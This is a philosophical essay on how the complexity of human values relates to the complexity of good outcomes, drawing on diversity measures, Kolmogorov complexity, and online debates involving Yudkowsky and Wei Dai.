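Kent concludes that any discount for exact copies must extend to lives that are nearly the same. If a perfect copy of Alice adds little value, so must a copy in which one point of her visual field once flickers to a different shade. Supporters of the discount therefore need a measure of the distance between lives. Kent recognizes a danger that two people with similar houses, jobs and opinions might then count for less than two people chosen at random. He suggests that any sensible measure might treat all present-day humans as infinitely far apart, but he isn't sure that the same would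 hold for worker ants, cows or sheep.

A commenter on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, named Stuart, worked on the same problem. If each person counts only for the information needed to describe how she differs from someone else, extreme eccentrics count as complete people and everyone else as less. Stuart's remedy is a cap:

M(a, b) = min(D(a, b), 1)

D is the informational distance between two people, scaled so that the cut-off is 1, and M is how much the second person adds. A copy at a distance of 0.1 adds a tenth of a person, while an ordinary neighbour and an eccentric each add one, because both are at or beyond the cut-off. Another commenter called the cut-off ad hoc, which is fair if it is supposed to follow from information theory. Stuart defends it on the grounds that giving people different moral status is dangerous in practice.

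Phil Goetz, in the same discussion, accepted that similarity reduces value and argued that the ten-billionth human may be worth less than the last spotted owl. Someone asked him how to identify the ten-billionth human. This is a good question because any of the ten billion could be the "extra" one, just as any of the thousand identical sufferers could be the last whose pain counts.

### Five ways to stock two libraries

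Vidal and Delahaye meet the problem of copies when they ask how we should increase organised complexity across many people, countries or planets. They list five possible goals, which are to maximise:

- the depth of everything taken together
- the sum of the depths of the parts
- the depth of the least complex part
- the depth of the most complex part
- the product of the depths

Suppose a county is choosing between five equally expensive plans for the libraries in its two towns, Northam and Southam. For simplicity, assume all the books are equally deep and unrelated, so that we can measure a collection's depth by counting its different titles. The figures are in thousands.

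| Plan | Northam | Southam | In both | Together | Sum | Least | Most | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 11 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 14 | 3 | 11 | 33 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| D | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| E | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 40 |

Plan A has the greatest depth when the libraries are taken together, because they share no titles. Plan B has the largest sum of the libraries' separate depths, which counts shared titles twice. Plan C is best for the worse library, D is best for the better one, and E has the highest product of the two depths. Even if the county knows the depth of every book, it still has to decide which of these measures to use before it can choose a plan.

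Vidal and Delahaye don't choose between the goals, and they correctly point out that people who want to maximise happiness face the same choice. But only the first goal ranks a whole state by its own complexity. The other four depend on where somebody draws the boundaries between parts. If the county merged Northam and Southam into one town, there would be only one part, so all five rules would give the same number and Plan A would win under each of them. A councillor who prefers Plan C presumably thinks that people in Southam deserve as good a library as people in Northam, which is a view about fairness.

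The rules also give different results for the thousand identical lives. Switching off 999 of them hardly changes the depth of the whole or of the most complex part, but it reduces the sum of the parts' depths by 99.9%. The depth of the least complex part falls to zero, but only if a computer that has stopped still counts as a part.

Vidal and Delahaye say that destroying one of 100 copies of a book is less serious than destroying the last one. They also value copies because they give people access to works they can build on. That access is a good reason to put the same novel in both towns, but it concerns what the second copy is useful for.

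### Counting each feature once

Economists' measures of diversity, developed for choices such as which species to protect, also give little weight to near-duplicates. They address the problem of the red and blue cars, which counted as two full options when we ranked menus by size. In *On Diversity*, Weitzman (1992) calculates the value of a collection from the distances between pairs of items. In his simplest formula, each new item adds its distance from the nearest item already present, so an exact duplicate adds zero.

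Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, instead give each feature a weight and define the diversity of a collection as the total weight of its members' features, counting each feature once however many members share it. Their handbook chapter *Diversity* illustrates this with whales, rhinoceroses and sharks. Suppose that being a mammal has a weight of 3, the features unique to whales and those unique to rhinos have weights of 4 each, and those unique to sharks have a weight of 7. Each species alone then scores 7. Whales and sharks together score 14, but whales and rhinos score only 11 because "mammal" counts once. All three score 18.

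Weitzman's simple formula also gives 18, in whatever order we add the species. The two methods can give different answers if living in the ocean is another feature, with a weight of 2. The total weight is now 20. If we start with rhinos (7), then add sharks (9) and finally whales, the formula gives 22, because it counts whales as adding 6, their difference from the nearest species, the rhino. But whales add only 4, since the rhinos already supply "mammal" and the sharks supply "ocean". Nehring and Puppe show that the formula is reliable when the features are nested, as biological categories are, so that any two groups either don't overlap or one contains the other.

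Counting features is a better way to discount copies than counting bits, because a million coin flips then add nothing if nobody gives any weight to their pattern. Nehring and Puppe also show that if someone's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and she never prefers one lottery to another that gives every relevant feature a higher chance of being present, then her utility function is a diversity function of this kind. So an agent can coherently value a second copy less than the first, but the weights on features come from her preferences.

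The measure depends only on which features exist somewhere. A second whale therefore adds value only by making the species more likely to survive, and a healthy whale scores no higher than a sick one unless health is among the features. Nehring and Puppe also rule out negative weights, so adding a species can never lower a collection's value, even if the species is a harmful parasite such as the Guinea worm.

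## If what we value is complex, must a good outcome be complex?

A utility function that counts features needs a list of the features and a weight for each. The list is short for whales, rhinos and sharks. Yudkowsky thinks that a list of everything humans value would be very long and couldn't be shortened much. His complexity-of-value thesis concerns a computer program that must rank possible futures without consulting humans. He argues that the program must have high Kolmogorov complexity for its rankings to be even adequate by human standards. The thesis is about the utility function, not about states, but one might easily infer that a future satisfying such values would have to be complex too.

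### Why human values might not compress

Yudkowsky starts from Frankena's list of goods, which includes freedom, friendship, self-expression, and "adventure and novelty". Some of these look like means to others. People often become happier when they get more freedom, so freedom may matter only because it leads to happiness. To test this, Yudkowsky asks what a very powerful agent would do if it cared only about happiness. It would make vast numbers of brains and set each to maximum pleasure, because this would produce more happiness than giving people freedom. Anyone who thinks this future lacks something must value other things besides happiness.

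He also imagines programmers trying to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When the programmers object, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a convincing simulation. The programmers reply that friendships should be with real people, and the AI asks what makes a friendship good. Each of the programmers' answers contains something that nobody could have worked out from the earlier ones.

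Yudkowsky thinks that finding out facts has a simple core, but he doubts that values do. In his view, much of finding out facts comes down to preferring hypotheses that are simple and that fit the evidence. That may be why brains that evolved to find fruit and avoid poisonous snakes could later discover general relativity.

He expects attempts to summarise human values to fail because most long strings have no short description. He says that fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes has a description of 990 bytes. (The true fraction is far smaller, less than one in 2⁷⁹, because saving ten bytes means saving 80 bits.) But this argument applies to strings picked at random, and human values did not arise that way. Charles Bennett's table of planetary positions also looks irregular, yet it has a fairly short description.

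Yudkowsky has a better argument from human evolution. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, he points out that natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of a gene, but humans don't have that goal. Early animals couldn't reason about their descendants, but they evolved to enjoy things that tended to go with having them, such as sugar, sex and allies. When humans later became able to plan, they looked for ways to get more of what they already enjoyed, which is why they invented both biscuits and condoms. He calls the result "a thousand shards of desire". If he is right, human values contain many historical accidents, which take bits to describe.

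It is less clear how many bits it takes to describe what we value. In the comments on *complexity based moral values*, Dmytry argued that simple laws of physics produced human morality, so one could describe it with a simulation of evolution and the serial number of a run that produced it. Even if only one simulated society in a trillion developed principles we would call moral, the serial number would take just 40 bits. cousin_it replied that a machine building a good future would also need details such as what food people like and whom they find attractive. Each extra detail makes the matching societies rarer and the serial number longer.

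Yudkowsky considers a similar case, a short program that reruns evolution, discards a hundred billion intelligent species and keeps one that resembles humanity. He excludes it because it would take more computation than anyone could run, and because creating and discarding all those minds would be wrong. His thesis is therefore about programs that are both feasible and ethical to run. Human values may have a fairly short description but very great logical depth.

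### An alien with one extra value

In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010), Wei Dai accepts that human values are complex but questions whether a good outcome must therefore be complex too. He imagines an alien who has all the values of a typical human, plus a desire to fill the universe with orgasmium, matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. This desire matters far more to the alien than all his other goals, but as long as he can't fulfill it, he behaves much like anybody else. If he passed his values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe would become rather simple, even though his values are no less complex than ours.

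Humans might be more like the alien than they realise. Wei Dai suspects that most of our values are easy to satisfy once we have the resources of a galaxy. Suppose Ana has a hundred such values. Each gives her one point per unit of resources, up to 10 units. She also has one value that gives her only 0.01 points per unit but has no limit. With 1,000 units, she spends everything on the hundred values and scores 1,000 points. With a billion units, she spends the first 1,000 in the same way and the other 999,999,000 on the unlimited value, for a total of 10,000,990 points.

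An AI with only the unlimited value would score 10,000,000 points, a loss of about 0.01 per cent. Wei Dai concludes that if only a few human values keep growing with resources, programmers might secure nearly everything people want by building in just those few, perhaps by hand. They wouldn't need a method for extracting people's full preferences, and such a method could go wrong. They would have to compare the value lost by leaving out the other values with the value they might lose through errors in extraction.

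As Wei Dai says, this assumes that values add up. If we instead multiplied the points from the unlimited value by the share of the other hundred that Ana has satisfied, an AI that ignored the hundred would score zero. Yudkowsky thinks human values often behave like this and calls them fragile. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of a good life might achieve none of the value of such a life instead of 95%, for instance if the missing bytes contained the requirement that somebody be conscious.

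Wei Dai didn't claim to know which of our values scale, and he worried that readers would use his post to defend their "One Great Moral Principle". His argument also needs a qualification, because a future can be simple almost everywhere and still be complex as a whole. With a billion units, Ana still uses 1,000 of them for her hundred ordinary values, and that small corner of the universe could hold a civilisation as intricate as ours. If everything else is uniform, describing it takes hardly any extra bits, so the whole future has about the same Kolmogorov complexity as the corner. The unlimited value might also call for variety, for example if Ana wanted as many different happy lives as possible.

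### How complex can the best state be?

One of the commenters on the post stated a limit on the complexity of the best outcome. Let S be a finite set of possible states and u a utility function that a program can compute. A search program can go through S one state at a time, calculate u for each, and print the best state, x*. It needs a description of S, a description of u and some fixed instructions for searching, so

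K(x*) ≤ K(S) + K(u) + c

If several states tie for best, x* is the first one that the program reaches.

A set can have a much shorter description than most of its members. Suppose a town hall is getting a floor of a million tiles, each black or white. "All floors of a million black or white tiles" takes a few hundred bits at most, although most of the floors take about a million. Three councillors score the floors differently:

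| Councillor | Score for a floor | Complexity of the utility function | Best floor | Complexity of the best floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edith | One point per white tile | A few hundred bits | All white | A few hundred bits |
| Frank | One point per tile that matches a chart of a million coin flips | About a million bits | A copy of the chart | About a million bits |
| Grace | The same as Frank, except that an all-white floor gets two million points | About a million bits | All white | A few hundred bits |

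Grace is in the same position as Wei Dai's alien. Her utility function is as complex as Frank's, because both contain the whole chart, but she wants the same floor as Edith. So a complex utility function can have either a complex or a simple best state. In this example, a simple utility function must have a simple best state, because the set of floors is also simple.

This bound applies even to someone who pursues complexity by a computable measure. Suppose a fourth councillor wants the floor that a certain compression program shrinks least, and the program is 50,000 bits long. The program can't compress her favourite floor, but "the first floor that this program shrinks least" identifies it exactly, so its true complexity is little more than 50,000 bits. The bound doesn't apply to Clara, whose utility is Kolmogorov complexity itself, because no program can compute her utility function. Her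 favourite floor takes about a million bits to describe.

The bound is much looser for the real world. S would have to be the set of futures that can follow from the present, and a full description of the present may take an enormous number of bits. Agents also choose between lotteries rather than states, so chance can add bits that come from neither the present nor anybody's values.

The bound doesn't limit logical depth. The search program would have to score all 2^1,000,000 possible floors, but a long search doesn't prove that its result is deep. The same search finds Edith's white floor, which is as shallow as a million zeros because a short program can produce it quickly. Some results may have no short program that is also fast, and these would have short descriptions and great depth. Szabo (1994), in *Measuring Complexity*, suggests that depth comes closer to measuring value than the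 number of bits does. His example is that a hot gas and the DNA of a California condor both take many bits to describe, but the gas is shallow. Someone who agrees with him, as Vidal and Delahaye would, can accept the bound.

### Simple goals with intricate results

In the same discussion, a commenter, Tim, complained of the opposite mistake, assuming that a complex outcome must come from complex values. He pointed out that "Have as many offspring as possible" is a very short goal, yet it leads to immense diversity. The simple goal of winning at Go has led people to write elaborate programs. Even filling the universe with orgasmium would require starships, nuclear fusion and perhaps the conquest of other civilisations.

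These examples seem to contradict the bound. Other commenters replied that Tim was using "complex" to mean intricate or difficult rather than long to describe. The Mandelbrot set, for example, is endlessly detailed, but a one-line formula generates it.

An object can be simple in Kolmogorov's sense and still be deep. For example, the rules of Go and an instruction to examine every possible continuation define perfect play, and both probably fit in a few thousand bits. A book that listed a best move for each of a million nearly empty boards, in some standard order, would contain about nine million bits of text. The book would be simple, because the rules, the search instruction and the order of the boards describe it completely. But no computer could fill it in by any known method, so it would also be extremely deep unless somebody finds a shortcut.

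A full description of every species, by contrast, would have to include the results of billions of years of chance mutations, which don't follow from the goal of leaving offspring. Tim made a similar point about a civilisation that conquers a galaxy. Specifying a particular one takes many bits, and he thought those bits would come from the galaxy.

One commenter claimed that simple problems never have complex solutions. Tim's counterexample was the problem of finding a root of sin x. Every whole multiple of π is a root, so multiplying π by a random million-digit integer gives a solution with a very long description. The commenter then weakened the claim to say that no simple problem has *only* complex solutions. This agrees with the bound, which covers only the first of any tied states. An agent with a simple goal can still end up in a complex state if it doesn't care which of many equally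 good states it gets.

The four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, has a proof with a short description, "the first valid proof in a list of all possible proofs". So the theorem is not another counterexample, though it looked like one because its only known proofs are very complicated. The description doesn't help mathematicians, because nobody could find the proof that way in practice.

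Tim's starships are better evidence that complexity is useful than that it is good in itself. An agent with a very simple goal might have to build them, but would have no reason to keep them once it had achieved that goal. Another commenter said that the agent would need no machinery if a magic button could fill the universe with orgasmium. The commenter added that most people don't value such machinery for its own sake.

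### The kinds of novelty a good future needs

Yudkowsky thinks a simple, repetitive future would be almost worthless to humans. *Value is Fragile* describes a mind that has almost all human values but never gets bored, so it spends the rest of time replaying one excellent experience. Removing one human value leads to a simple future here, just as adding one did for Wei Dai's alien.

Only some kinds of variety would help. Yudkowsky observes that people don't get bored with breathing or the laws of physics. Nor should they get bored with very general activities such as thinking, which can take endless different forms. Between these extremes, he believes, a good life needs a steady supply of new things to learn. Playing one level of a video game forever would be dull, even if the shade of the pixels changed slightly each time. Random shades could add any number of bits to the description of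 such a life, so Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure the novelty he wants.

Yudkowsky develops the idea in *Complex Novelty* (2008) using Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as a computer program. Peer has altered himself to love carving table legs and has made 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying because Peer learned nothing from the latest leg that he hadn't learned from the others. A person solving her first Rubik's Cube, by contrast, can learn general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone, though she will learn less from her second.

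Learning uses up novelty, and clever people use it up faster. But learning also brings problems that used to be impossible within reach, and Yudkowsky thinks the supply of novelty may never run out. He supports this with the busy beaver function, which gives the longest finite running time of any program of a given size. No program can compute this function for every size, so larger programs seem to keep doing new things that no summary covers. He admits that this argument is suggestive, not conclusive.

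This kind of novelty is close to Schmidhuber's compression progress. But Yudkowsky cites Schmidhuber's theory as a warning against reducing all value to one principle, and treats novelty as one value among many. A life full of novelty would probably be deep, but it needn't have a high Kolmogorov complexity. A woman who discovered a new theorem every day for a billion years might never be bored, yet a short program that proves theorems in order could list everything she found.

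Several commenters on *Complex Novelty* disagreed with its view of carving table legs. One couldn't see why solving another irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than carving another leg. A second defended the pleasure of making things without having to learn from each one, and noted that four legs make a table. Elsewhere, a commenter named Robin objected that many people are happy to win money and status in the same way year after year. Yudkowsky answered that their lives look repetitive only from a distance, since they don't eat the same food every day or see the same film on every trip to the cinema. His reply is fair, but it is better evidence that people like variety than that they like insight.

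#### Would any rational agent get bored?

An agent that never tried anything new would miss better options, but once it has found a good one, boredom can make it worse off. Suppose Dora will spend 1,000 evenings in a city with countless restaurants. She is equally likely to rate each one anywhere from 0 to 100, and she cares only about the total of her ratings for those evenings. Her best plan is to try new places until she finds one she rates about 97, which takes some thirty tries on average. Trying another would then lose her about 47 points that evening on average, more than she could expect to gain over her remaining evenings. So she eats at the same restaurant more than 900 times.

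Yudkowsky expects a paperclip maximiser to behave the same way. It would look for better methods of making paperclips as long as searching was worthwhile, then use the best one repeatedly. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011), one commenter insisted that efficient agents do exhibit boredom while they have much left to explore. Another asked whether that was like saying that such agents experience hunger whenever they need to eat to live. The comparison is a good one, because Dora tries new restaurants only when she expects to gain by it, whereas someone who values novelty would sometimes accept a worse dinner for the sake of variety.

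### What if our values are simple after all?

In 2011 Wei Dai questioned the complexity-of-value thesis. People act as if they value many things, but he wondered how many they would still endorse in reflective equilibrium, where further thought no longer changes their principles or intuitions. Most apparent values might be mere behaviour that people would discard as they reflected. Explaining how evolution gave people so many desires doesn't establish which ones they would keep.

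cousin_it asked Wei Dai whether he would discard boredom, and Wei Dai thought it plausible. He sometimes wished he got bored less easily. He felt averse to a future in which everything was easy and repetitive, but he suspected the aversion came from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, which isn't a good basis for deciding the future of the universe.

One commenter replied that brains hold so much accidental detail that a short summary of their values would be as surprising as finding all the air in a room lined up on a grid in one corner. Wei Dai answered that some of this detail, such as a tendency to curse at random in someone with Tourette's syndrome, clearly isn't part of what people value, and that nobody had shown that much of the rest is. This answer seems sufficient, because the comparison with air assumes that values are a typical product of the brain's details,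 which is what Wei Dai doubts.

A stronger objection was that even utilitarianism is more complicated than it looks. A utilitarian has to decide how to count duplicate minds, how to compare infinite worlds, and whether storing a bigger number in a computer's register can make its pleasure ten times more valuable. The example of the thousand identical lives showed how much can depend on how duplicates are counted. But another commenter pointed out that this suggests all values are complex and doesn't show that human values are much more complex than a pleasure maximiser's.

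Another argument was that some values lead people to keep them. A mother who loves her children is unlikely to choose to stop loving them, however long she reflects. From this, cousin_it concluded that the result of unlimited self-modification depends heavily on where a person starts. He would begin by strengthening his safeguards against simplifying his values, while Wei Dai would begin by weakening his. They could end up with very different values, in which case both might be right about themselves.

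Whether a person should want simple values depends partly on whether there are moral facts. If there are, her intuitions may be imperfect evidence of them, and a simple theory that fits most of the evidence could be a good guess, as in physics. A commenter on *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* observes that if value depends on what humans are like, it can be complex because they are. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why someone who doesn't believe in an objective moral truth should fit her intuitions to simple principles. She may still want to, perhaps because she dislikes arbitrary distinctions. But she would be putting one of her preferences ahead of others, and another person could reasonably choose differently.

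### Is complexity a result or a goal?

Most of the evidence supports the comment on *complexity based moral values* that complexity results from what people value and is not something to strive for. A game with randomly shaded pixels has more bits than the original, and an empty blockchain probably has more depth than most novels, yet hardly anyone would want either. Frank wants a complex floor, but only because it matches his chart. If the chart had been blank, he would have been just as happy with plain white tiles.

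The remark goes too far if it means that nobody wants complexity for its own sake. *Thou Art Godshatter* lists complexity, along with novelty, elegance and challenge, among the tastes that humans evolved. A third of the people in Güçlütürk's experiment liked patterns more as they became more complex. In response to the comparison with consistency, Dmytry pointed out that consistent belief systems are extremely useful in mathematics even when they have no link to reality, and complexity may play a similar role in art. A pianist may learn a fugue because it is intricate, and the intricacy is then part of what she wants. But she wouldn't bother to learn a fugue of randomly chosen notes, even though it would take more bits to write down.
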